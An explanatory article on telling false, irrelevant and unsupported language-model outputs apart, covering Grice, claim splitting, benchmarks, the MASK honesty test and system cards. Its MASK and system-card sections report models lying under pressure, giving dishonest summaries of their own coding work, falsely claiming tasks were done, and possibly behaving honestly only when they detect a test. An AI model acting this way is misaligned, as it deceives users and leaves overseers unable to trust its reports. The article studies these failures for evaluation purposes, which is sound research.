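# False, irrelevant and unsupported outputs: telling them apart when measuring the honesty of language models

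## What makes an answer false, irrelevant or unsupported

A language model's answer may contain a statement that is untrue, one that is true but has no bearing on the question, or one that nothing available to the model justifies. Researchers who measure models' honesty or accuracy often record these failures under a single label, such as "hallucination", whose meaning varies from test to test. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that some tests apply it to answers that conflict with facts about the world, and others to answers that depart from a given document.

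Strictly speaking, we usually judge individual claims rather than whole answers. A claim is a single statement within an answer that can be right or wrong on its own. It relates to the world, to the question, to the grounds for it, and to the belief of whoever makes it.

An answer is *false* if it does not match the world, regardless of what the speaker thinks or what any document contains. It is *irrelevant* if it does not help to answer the question asked, even if it is true. A false claim can still be relevant. If someone asks when a shop closes, "The shop closes at nine" is relevant even if it closes at eight, because the claim would settle the question if it were true.

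When a model is given a document to work from, a claim is *unsupported by the source* if the document neither states nor implies it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for support by putting "According to" and the name of the passage in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. The test allows for inference. A passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the passage itself is correct.

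A source can also *contradict* a claim, which is stronger than failing to support it. Valjakka and colleagues write R ⊨ c when the source R supports the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. For many claims a source does neither, because most documents don't cover most subjects.

A claim is *unwarranted* if the speaker lacks adequate grounds for making it, or for making it so confidently. These grounds need not come from a document. *Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers.

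A speaker is *honest* when what they say matches what they believe or, for a language model, what it believes as far as anyone can tell. *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations, follows earlier work by Evans and colleagues in calling an answer dishonest if it departs from the model's internal "beliefs", and non-truthful if it is factually wrong, whatever those beliefs are. Usage is not settled, though. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts confidently presenting wrong answers as dishonest, whereas under a definition based on belief, a confident wrong answer is dishonest only if the model believes something else.

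### One question, eight answers

Suppose someone asks a model, "When did work on the Eiffel Tower finish, and how long did it take?" Work began in January 1887 and finished on 31 March 1889, according to *The Eiffel Tower*, a page on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire. Google Arts & Culture's *The Construction of the Eiffel Tower* gives the building time as two years, two months and five days.

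However, the model has to work from this invented passage, which contains two mistakes: "Work on the Eiffel Tower took four years and finished in 1889. It is a wrought-iron tower with five levels for visitors." The tower actually took just over two years to build and has three levels for visitors. Here is one answer for each combination of the three properties.

| True? | Relevant? | Supported by the passage? | Answer |
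|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Work finished in 1889. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Work finished on 31 March 1889. |
| Yes | No | Yes | It is a wrought-iron tower. |
| Yes | No | No | The tower stands on the Champ de Mars. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Work took four years. |
| No | Yes | No | Work finished on 14 July 1889. |
| No | No | Yes | The tower has five levels for visitors. |
| No | No | No | The tower stands on an island in the Seine. |

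"Work finished on 31 March 1889" is the best reply in the table to the first half of the question, but it is unsupported because the passage gives only the year. The model copied "Work took four years" accurately from the passage, so that answer is supported, but it is false because the passage is wrong. A grader who checks answers only against the passage would therefore reject the first answer and accept the second.

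All eight rows are consistent with the same facts, question and passage, so truth, relevance and support are logically independent. Knowing whether a claim has any two of these properties never settles whether it has the third. This result depends on the source being fallible. If the passage contained no mistakes, everything it stated or implied would be true, and the two rows with false but supported answers would be empty. Checking an answer against a good source is therefore a reasonable way to check its truth, but the inference depends entirely on the source's quality. If the source is bad, even a contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is false. For example, the passage contradicts "Work took a little over two years", which is true.

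A speaker could give any of the eight answers while believing or disbelieving it. Someone who repeats the four years because they trust the passage has made an honest mistake, but a person who knows the answer is wrong and still gives it may be lying.

The logical independence of the three failures does not establish that they have different causes. A cough and a fever can each occur without the other, yet a single virus often causes both. Whether false, irrelevant and unsupported claims come from separate processes inside a model is an empirical question that a table of examples cannot answer.

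### Grice's maxims

The classic statement of this division is in the philosopher Paul Grice's work on language. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) proposes that people in conversation generally follow a cooperative principle, each contributing what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. The principle covers four categories of more specific rules, or maxims. Quantity concerns giving enough information and not too much, and Manner concerns being clear and orderly. The other two, Quality and Relation, contain the distinctions between false, unsupported and irrelevant answers.

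Quality has a general rule, "Try to make your contribution one that is true", and two specific maxims under it. The first is "Do not say what you believe to be false." The second rules out claims for which the speaker has too little evidence.

Relation has just one maxim, "Be relevant."

The rules cover all four relations of a claim, but they constrain its relation to the world least. The first maxim forbids saying what one *believes* false, whether or not it is false. Only the general rule mentions truth, and it requires only that the speaker try to say what is true. Someone who reads in a normally reliable encyclopedia that the tower took four years to build, and repeats this, makes a false claim without breaking either of the specific maxims, and has tried to speak truly.

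The second maxim also differs from a test of support by a source, because it concerns all the evidence the speaker has, wherever it comes from. A person who learned the date of 31 March at school can state it with adequate evidence, even though the passage does not contain it. But someone who knows the passage to be careless has poor grounds for repeating the figure of four years, even though the passage plainly supports it.

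Grice acknowledged that "Be relevant" explains little. He found questions about the kinds of relevance, and how relevance shifts during a conversation, exceedingly difficult, and he left them to later work. One of his analogies shows why relevance depends on the moment. If I am mixing the ingredients for a cake, I do not expect my helper to hand me a good book, or even an oven cloth, though I may need the cloth a little later.

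He also noticed that the maxims can clash when a speaker lacks the evidence to be as informative as the listener needs. Someone who remembers only that the tower dates from the late 1880s must either answer vaguely or give an exact year that the evidence does not support. A test that penalises vagueness encourages them to give the exact year.

Grice proposed his maxims to explain how people convey more than they literally say, but researchers have since turned them into standards for grading language models. The results depend on how researchers define Quality. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) includes both truthfulness and honesty under Quality and keeps them distinct. *Not What, But How* (2026) is an audit in which a language model marks replies for each maxim separately. It defines Quality as appearing genuine and reliable in style and explicitly does not assess factual correctness,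 so a high Quality mark in that audit is not evidence that the reply was true.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Real answers contain many claims, unlike the eight answers about the tower, which contain one each. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on any of them would be wrong about part of the sentence.

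Their remedy was to break each biography into short statements with one piece of information apiece. Human annotators then marked every statement as irrelevant to the request or, if it was relevant, as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

score = number of supported statements ÷ number of all statements,

and the score of a model is the average over the answers it did not decline to give. Min and colleagues chose support by a trusted source over truth as such, partly because sources can conflict. The published percentages also show that irrelevant statements stay in the total, so each lowers the score exactly as an unsupported one does. PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%, and irrelevant statements cost it more than unsupported ones did. The score alone does not reveal this.

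Programs now do most of the splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that uses a language model in three steps. It first selects the sentences, or parts of sentences, that can be verified, and drops opinions. Next it resolves ambiguities, such as what "they" or "next year" refers to, and sets a sentence aside if the context does not make the meaning clear. Finally, it divides what remains into separate claims. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes one claim about California and another about New York. This division has no natural stopping point, since one could go on to extract "California exists".

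Losing context is a bigger danger. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that, in a podcast on electric vehicles, John Smith supports government regulations. If the sentence is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may judge the claim false after finding that Smith opposes regulating something else. They therefore ask that claims follow from the original text, cover everything checkable in it, and keep any context that would change the verdict.

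Keeping the context in a claim also has a drawback, which *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates with the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Scored as one claim, the statement fails completely even if only the year is wrong. *TriQua* therefore scores the core statement and each qualification separately.

The way an answer is split into claims affects the numbers that studies report. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. Splitting also changes the score. In the answer "Work finished on 31 March 1889 and took four years", the date is right and the duration is wrong, so the answer is half true if it is split into two claims. If the date is further split into year, month and day, three of the four claims are true. Scores from different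 splitting methods are therefore not comparable.

### Benchmarks, reference answers, judges and rewards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark, a standard test for models, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. One well-known benchmark for multi-step reasoning uses school mathematics problems as the task and an exact match on the final answer as the metric. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and finds that 61.2% defined their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities. It recommends measuring the parts separately in such cases. Honesty, truth, relevance and support are obvious candidates for separate measurement.

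*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) splits long answers into claims and labels each claim separately for factual correctness and for faithfulness to the retrieved text.

A *reference answer* is the answer that a benchmark's makers have stored as correct, often just a word or a date. Suppose the reference for the tower is "1889" and a model answers "31 March 1889". The day and month are true but missing from the reference, so a grader who requires the reference to support everything in the answer will mark it wrong, while one who checks only for false statements will mark it right. Valjakka and colleagues call these criteria reference faithfulness and factual correctness, respectively.

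Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% applied the criterion at least partly through exact matching, 13.0% through human ratings, and 17.1% through an *AI judge*, a language model that grades a model's output. Those figures only go up to 2024. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) described AI judges as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

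They tested 21 of these judges. On one set of answer pairs that experts had compared, the judges agreed with the experts' preferences in 79% to 85% of cases, leaving out ties. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Since the experts had recorded which answer they preferred, even perfect agreement would not show that a judge can tell a false answer from an irrelevant one.

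A *reward* is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The number often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers trained on human comparisons between answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls such a signal "at best a proxy" for what the developers want. Developers can build a reward from separate parts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds together one term for the share of claims that are factual, one for the amount of factual detail, and one for whether an AI judge prefers the answer to a comparison model's answer in general quality and relevance. The model still trains on the sum, so a gain on one term can make up for a loss on another.

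## False answers, honest mistakes and lies

Whether an answer is false depends on the world, not on the speaker, so marking it false does little to identify what went wrong. Suppose two models both say that work on the Eiffel Tower took four years, when it took just over two. One has learned the wrong figure. The other gives the right figure when asked neutrally, but switches to four years when a client wants the job to sound bigger. Better information would correct the first model's mistake but wouldn't stop the second from lying.

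In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe this with three properties of an AI system, each holding for every statement S:

- *truthful*: if the system states S, then S is true;
- *honest*: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- *undeluded*: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, because it states only what it believes, and its beliefs are true. An honest system that has false beliefs can still make false statements. A truthful answer can also be dishonest. Suppose a project took two years, but a model believes it took four and has been instructed to say two. If it follows the instruction, its answer is true, but it is dishonest because the model believes it to be false.

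### A standard that does not require reading beliefs

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be honest, but they would build rules and institutions around truthfulness, mainly because nobody has a dependable way to tell what an arbitrary system believes. A developer who wanted a system to lie without being caught could make it hard to interpret. Training might have the same effect without anyone intending it, if lying freely earned the system more reward and so pushed it towards forms on which honesty checks don't work.

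They also worry about systems with many parts. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false, we might say that the company lied even though she did not. In the same way, a network of AI components could lie without any single component saying something it disbelieved.

One objection to honesty rules is that a system can satisfy them by changing its beliefs instead of its statements. If training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, the easiest way for the system to earn both rewards is to believe the falsehood. A developer could arrange this on purpose and activate the false belief only when it would mislead customers.

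For these reasons *Truthful AI* defines an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. It also proposes a broader standard, that systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what the system had access to and what current AI can understand, but not on the system's motive. A model that repeats the four-year figure from a source it had good reason to trust has not been negligent.

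This standard covers warrant as well as truth, since it also depends on whether the speaker had adequate grounds for the statement. Somebody still has to decide which statements are probably false. Evans and colleagues take seriously the danger that governments could capture such a body for propaganda or censorship, or that its rulings could become orthodoxy. Reading a model's beliefs avoids that problem, because one can show that the model contradicted them without deciding whether they are true.

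### TruthfulQA

A system that never states anything is perfectly truthful and honest by the definitions above. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, dealt with this by scoring answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as the idea that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. The informativeness score measured whether the answer reduced the uncertainty that the question raised.

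The best model in the original tests, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions, but much of that score came from answers that gave no useful information. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For people, the figures were 94% and 87%.

TruthfulQA became known for finding that larger models did worse, because they had absorbed more human misconceptions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that even larger models later reversed this trend. They object to treating such tests as measures of honesty. A model can score higher on TruthfulQA by learning more facts, without any change in its willingness to say things it believes are false.

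### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, attempts what *Truthful AI* advised against relying on: it tries to establish what a model believes, then checks whether the model will contradict it. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each begins with a proposition that has one part left open, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

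A *pressure prompt*, written by a person, gives the model a reason to answer falsely. Some prompts put the model in a role where a well-known fact is inconvenient. Others tell it a fact privately and push it to tell the user something different. The rest press it to stand by a false claim it has already made, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. Ren and colleagues excluded claims of "new evidence", which could lead a model to change its answer honestly, and obviously fictional scenes, where nobody would be deceived. They also excluded lies of omission.

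To find the model's belief, the testers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two questions about related details. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page for the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives the example of asking whether living woolly mammoths can be found in San Diego Zoo. A model that says no every time but then describes mammoths as a living species has not shown a consistent belief, so the testers record "no belief" and never a lie. Prompts that supply a fact privately come with no belief questions, because the testers assume that the model accepts what its instructions told it.

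An AI judge then works out how each response fills in the open part of the proposition, and a program compares the results. Write S for what the model states under pressure, B for its belief and T for the truth. The model lies when S ≠ B, and is inaccurate when B ≠ T. The published honesty score is

honesty = 1 − P(lie),

where P(lie) is the share of examples with a lie. T plays no part in the honesty score and S plays no part in the accuracy score, so a badly informed model can be fully honest and a well-informed one can lie all day. MASK's "accuracy" is therefore closer to being undeluded than to being truthful. It also follows that a lie in MASK need not be false, whereas *Truthful AI* requires that it is.

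Here are the results for twelve of the models, as percentages of examples. The third column combines all the examples that were neither honest statements nor lies, namely evasions, refusals and cases with no belief.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 79.6 |
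| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7 | 48.4 | 30.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27.2 | 43.5 | 29.3 | 76.7 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| o3-mini | 19.6 | 48.6 | 31.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 21.5 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, yet Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. A model's accuracy tells us little about how it behaves under pressure. Running each prompt only once also misses some lies. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying on that prompt if it lied in any run, GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%.

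Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the automatic pipeline agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. The accuracy column is also weaker because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the "true" answers wherever they agreed, and people reviewed only the cases where they disagreed. Any error the two models shared would therefore raise their own accuracy scores. This problem doesn't affect the honesty column, which is scored without using the "true" answers.

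### Larger models, and what the score leaves out

Across 27 models, accuracy was strongly correlated with the amount of computation used in training. The rank correlation was 87.3%, on a scale where 100% means two orderings match exactly and −100% means one reverses the other. The rank correlation between honesty and training computation was −59.9%. Ren and colleagues conclude that scale makes models more accurate but not more honest.

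The last row of the table suggests caution in concluding that this makes them less honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the lowest lie rate of the twelve and hence the best honesty score, 86.9%. But it made an honest statement in only 13.9% of cases. Mostly it either evaded the question or lacked the consistent belief it would need in order to lie.

A reader raised this problem under the LessWrong post announcing *The MASK Benchmark* and suggested comparing only honest statements and lies. Honest statements make up 64% of the two combined for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for Llama 3.2 1B. But this measure doesn't show that larger models are more honest in general. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share falls from 51% for the model with half a billion parameters to 32% for the one with 72 billion, while accuracy rises from 20.8% to 66.0%. Even this decline is hard to interpret, because random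 answers to yes-or-no propositions would also produce a figure near 50%, so the smallest models may be erratic rather than honest or dishonest.

The researchers' own check, which drops the no-belief cases and keeps the evasions, also gives a weaker negative correlation. In the LessWrong post, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale but not confident that it gets worse, which seems the right reading.

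Methods other than increasing scale might make models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 percentage points and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal activity towards patterns associated with honest prompts raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Neither method was designed to teach the models facts.

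Later results are consistent with this. On the leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the top score has reached 96.28%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.13% with extended reasoning and 72.27% without it. Not every newer model has improved. Llama 4 Maverick scores 49.73%, below the older Llama 3.1 405B at 61.40%. These scores are again 1 − P(lie), and Scale Labs puts evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a score of 96% does not mean that a model stated what it believed 96% of the time. Newer models may also score well partly because the prompt writers refined the pressure in their prompts against seven models from 2024 or earlier.

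### Does a model have a belief to contradict?

All of this is evidence about lying only if models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputed and adopt a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when it isn't under pressure to deceive, as long as its answers to related questions are consistent with it. They cite research on models' internals in support. One model trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally, and models that have encoded a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower use it across many prompts. In MASK, larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

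A sceptic can accept these findings and resist the conclusion. The instruction given with the neutral questions, "You are a helpful assistant", also assigns the model a role. Perhaps the model has one habit as an assistant and another as a press officer, and it is arbitrary to call the first its belief and the second its lie.

There is more reason to treat the neutral answer as the model's belief than the pressured one, though. The neutral answer has to stay consistent when the question is repeated and, for yes-or-no propositions, when related questions are asked. In the more capable models it is also usually correct, which suggests that it draws on what the model has learned about the world. When the researchers followed up GPT-4o's pressured answers with a question meant to take it out of its role, its account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear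 cases. This is decent evidence that the model has a stable default answer and departs from it under pressure. *Truthful AI* sets a slightly stricter standard for ascribing a belief, which should both predict what the system does when it acts competently and correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. MASK tests only behaviour, and whether internal signals of truth can fill that gap depends on whether they help cause the behaviour.

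The evidence for intent is weaker. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention that somebody accept the statement as true, but they built that intention into the scenarios and did not check for it in each response. A user who asks for disinformation and gets it is not deceived. The model has helped that user deceive future readers, which may be just as harmful but is closer to ghostwriting a lie than telling one. According to Scale Labs, directly requested falsehoods make up about half of the disinformation prompts and 15% to 25% of the other types.

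Many models clearly do assert, under pressure, the opposite of what they say when asked neutrally, but calling all of those assertions lies requires a further inference. Even without that inference, the contradictions are a serious problem for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's statements.

### What other tests call honesty

Other papers define honesty differently from MASK. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang and colleagues (2023), treats an honest model as one that answers when it knows and admits when it does not. Its score rewards admitting ignorance and penalises needless refusals. *BeHonest*, by Chern and colleagues (2024), covers awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, avoidance of deceit, and consistency between responses. A model could do well on one of these aspects of honesty and badly on another, and a single "honesty" label would hide the difference.

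The difference between a false answer and a lie matters when interpreting honesty scores. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models for use by Dutch public bodies, on behalf of the City of Amsterdam. Of all the models, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. These scores alone do not show that GPT-5 knew the answers and lied about them.

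The factuality score is the average of the scores on three general question sets translated into Dutch, one of which is TruthfulQA. The honesty score comes from a different set of 530 prompts, HonestcityBench. Each prompt involves a limitation: the information is out of date or insufficient, the question assumes something incorrect, the subject needs narrow expertise, or the user asks for something other than text. The score is the share of prompts on which three AI judges decide that the model appropriately acknowledged the limitation. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human ones.

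GPT-5 therefore failed to acknowledge a limitation on about 86% of these prompts. It may have believed the false assumption or failed to detect that its information was old. Neither would count as a lie under MASK. Every prompt calls for an admission, so the test cannot show whether a high-scoring model also claims ignorance on questions it can answer.

The finding still matters for a city council, which has good reason to worry about confident answers to unanswerable questions. Samson and colleagues suggest that the most capable models trade honesty for factuality, perhaps because training for perceived helpfulness rewards confidence. Mistral Medium 2505 and Mistral Large 3 fit that pattern, with factuality of 0.75 and 0.71 and honesty of 0.21 each. GPT-4o fits less well, since it is in the top band for factuality among these models and scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models, the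 two scores had a weak positive relationship. The researchers switched off extended reasoning or set it to its minimum, so the results may not apply to GPT-5 as many people use it.

The four tests treat a sincere false answer quite differently.

| Test | What it scores as honesty | A sincere but false answer |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Not contradicting one's own belief under pressure | Counts as honest |
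| *Alignment for Honesty* | Answering when one knows, admitting it when one does not | Counts against the model if it should have admitted ignorance |
| *BeHonest* | Self-knowledge, non-deception and consistency | Depends on the part of the test |
| HonestcityBench | Acknowledging a limitation when the prompt contains one | Fails if it overlooks the limitation |

### Honesty in the system cards of 2026

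Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report how they tested it. Within a single year, Anthropic changed what it covers under honesty in its cards. In one earlier card, the honesty chapter covered human feedback, factual questions, factual questions in several languages, and questions with false premises. In the "honesty and hallucinations" section of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic added MASK and a test of whether a model hallucinates inputs, acting as though it had received material or tool results that do not exist.

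Reporting accuracy and honesty under separate headings shows when one improves without the other. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview results, the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, up from about 46% for the best previous Claude model. Its score on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, equalled the previous best of 95.4%.

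Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports mixed results, and no single number could sensibly show whether the model is more honest than its predecessors. Under pressure it was less honest than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged that they would do little harm. On factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. It was also less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

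Agents that carry out long tasks can also be measured on how honestly they describe their own actions, which a quiz about the world cannot test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the June system card, reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's reporting shows that the rate of plain factual error depends heavily on whether one counts claims or responses. For GPT-5.2, an earlier model, AIgazine reports an incorrect-claim rate of 0.8% from OpenAI's card, but at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. Both figures can be right because a response can contain many claims. If each claim had a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with ten claims would contain an error about 8% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the model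 believed its errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This is a problem for any test of honesty under pressure, because a model that recognises a test might be honest only while it thinks someone is checking. OpenAI also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

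Some relevant evidence also appears outside the honesty sections. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on honesty, but it is the card's assessment of biological risks that describes the model citing literature of only shallow relevance and overestimating how new its ideas are (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Those are failures of relevance and of warrant.

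## Unsupported claims and how hallucination taxonomies classify them

People call a claim "unsupported" either because the model lacks adequate grounds for it or because the source document doesn't contain it. A model that overestimates how new its own ideas are lacks adequate grounds for its claim, but the claim doesn't depart from any particular document. A model that adds a true date to a summary may have excellent grounds for the date, even though the document doesn't contain it.

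Whether a source supports a claim depends only on the two texts, so anyone who has both can check it without knowing who made the claim or why. Warrant also depends on what evidence the speaker had and whether they relied on it. The table applies both ideas to the invented passage about the Eiffel Tower, which says the tower took four years to build and was finished in 1889.

| Answer | How the speaker arrived at it | Supported by the passage? | Warranted? |
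|---|---|---|---|
| Work finished on 31 March 1889. | Learned the date from a reliable history | No | Yes |
| Work finished on 31 March 1889. | Guessed the day and month | No | No |
| Work took four years. | Read the passage, with good reason to trust it | Yes | Yes |
| Work took four years. | Read the passage, knowing its author to be careless | Yes | No |
| Work finished in 1889. | Guessed the year without reading the passage | Yes | No |

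The top two rows contain the same true sentence. A grader who has only the answer, the passage and the facts cannot tell the two cases apart. Asking the question several times might help, since a model that was guessing would probably name other days too.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because a source is sometimes all the evidence a speaker has. If someone knows nothing about the tower beyond a passage they have good reason to trust, their claims about it are warranted only if the passage supports them. Language models are rarely in that position, because they can also draw on what they learned in training.

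### What entitles a speaker to assert something

The term "adequate grounds" does not specify how good the grounds have to be. Philosophers address this by looking for a norm of assertion, a rule for when a speaker may put a statement forward as true. Proposals by Timothy Williamson, Matthew Weiner and Jennifer Lackey have shaped much of the debate.

Williamson's rule for assertion is the most demanding. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, quotes it as "One must: assert p only if one knows p." Nobody can know something false, so the claim must be true. The speaker must also believe it, and not be right merely by luck.

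Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, defends the rule that people should assert only what they know, mainly with evidence from ordinary speech. "It is raining but I do not know it is" sounds absurd, even though it could be true of someone in a windowless room. Benton argues that it sounds absurd because the speaker claims to know that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies knowing it. The rule would also explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to somebody who never mentioned knowledge, and why people who are unsure add "I think".

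Weiner (2005) argues in *Must we know what we say?* that assertions should be true, but the speaker need not know that they are. He explains the cases that seem to favour the knowledge rule by adding general conversational norms that govern all speech acts. Benton summarises the view as implying that the truth norm also requires speakers to have evidence. That makes sense, because a speaker who wants to say only true things needs some way of telling which things are true.

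In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) argues that one should assert p only if it is reasonable for one to believe p, but she does not require p to be true. She adds a second condition, which Willard-Kyle quotes, that the speaker must assert p at least partly because it is reasonable for them to believe it. A model that would give the same confident answer whatever its documents contained would break this second condition, even if the documents happened to support the answer.

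The lottery case tests whether high probability is enough to justify an assertion. Suppose a lottery has sold a million tickets and the draw has taken place, but neither you nor your friend has seen the result. Your friend says, "Your ticket lost." This has a 99.9999% chance of being true, yet it seems improper to say, whereas "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would be fine.

Making the claim more probable would not solve the problem. If a newspaper misprints one football score in ten thousand, a reader who repeats a score from it is a hundred times as likely to be wrong as your friend, yet nobody would object to the reader doing so.

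Williamson can explain the oddness by saying that your friend does not know that the ticket lost. Weiner has to explain it by how conversation works in general, for instance by the fact that you would naturally assume your friend had seen the result. Lackey's basic rule seems to permit the statement, since believing it looks reasonable, but Willard-Kyle notes that Lackey's full account also has a rule against misleading assertions. The case does not settle which account is right. Benton reports that some people do not find the statement improper, including at least one prominent defender of the knowledge norm, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that many authors find the arguments for that norm unconvincing.

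Similarly, a language model asked whether some obscure person has won a Nobel Prize can answer "No" simply because almost nobody has. The answer will nearly always be right, even though the model has no information about that person.

Lackey's best-known objection to the knowledge norm is the *selfless assertion*, in which a speaker asserts a claim because she has strong evidence for it, even though reasons unrelated to the evidence keep her from believing it. In the standard example, a teacher's religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but she recognises how strong the scientific case is and teaches it to her class. She does not know what she asserts, because knowledge requires belief, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

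The teacher's case also shows that a warranted statement can be dishonest under some definitions. *Truthful AI* and MASK both define honesty in terms of what the speaker believes, so they would count the teacher as dishonest even though her pupils get a well-supported answer. A model would be in much the same position if it reported what its documents show but its default answer was different.

Willard-Kyle tries to account for both cases by requiring only that the speaker be *in a position to know*, meaning roughly that someone with the same evidence and circumstances but a different psychology could know the claim. The teacher meets this requirement, but your friend with the lottery ticket does not.

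### What the norms say about being right by luck

Someone who correctly guesses the date of the tower's completion is obviously lucky, but a person with good evidence can also be right by luck. Suppose a man reads the time from a clock that has always been reliable but stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is reasonable and true, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know the time. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who made such examples famous.

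| Speaker | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Reasonable-belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a date and is right | Improper | Meets the norm, but lacks the evidence that follows from it | Improper |
| Reads the right time from a stopped clock | Improper, but excusable | Proper | Proper |
| Repeats an error from a trusted encyclopedia | Improper, but excusable | Improper, but excusable | Proper |
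| Says "Your ticket lost", and it did | Improper | Meets the norm, but odd in conversation | Seems to meet the norm, but may mislead |
| Teaches evolution without believing it | Improper | Proper | Proper |

The excuses in the table come from Williamson's distinction between what is permissible and what is reasonable. A person can reasonably break a rule if they have good grounds for thinking they are keeping it. Critics of the knowledge norm reply that the person who repeats the encyclopedia's error does not deserve criticism, so they cannot have broken a norm.

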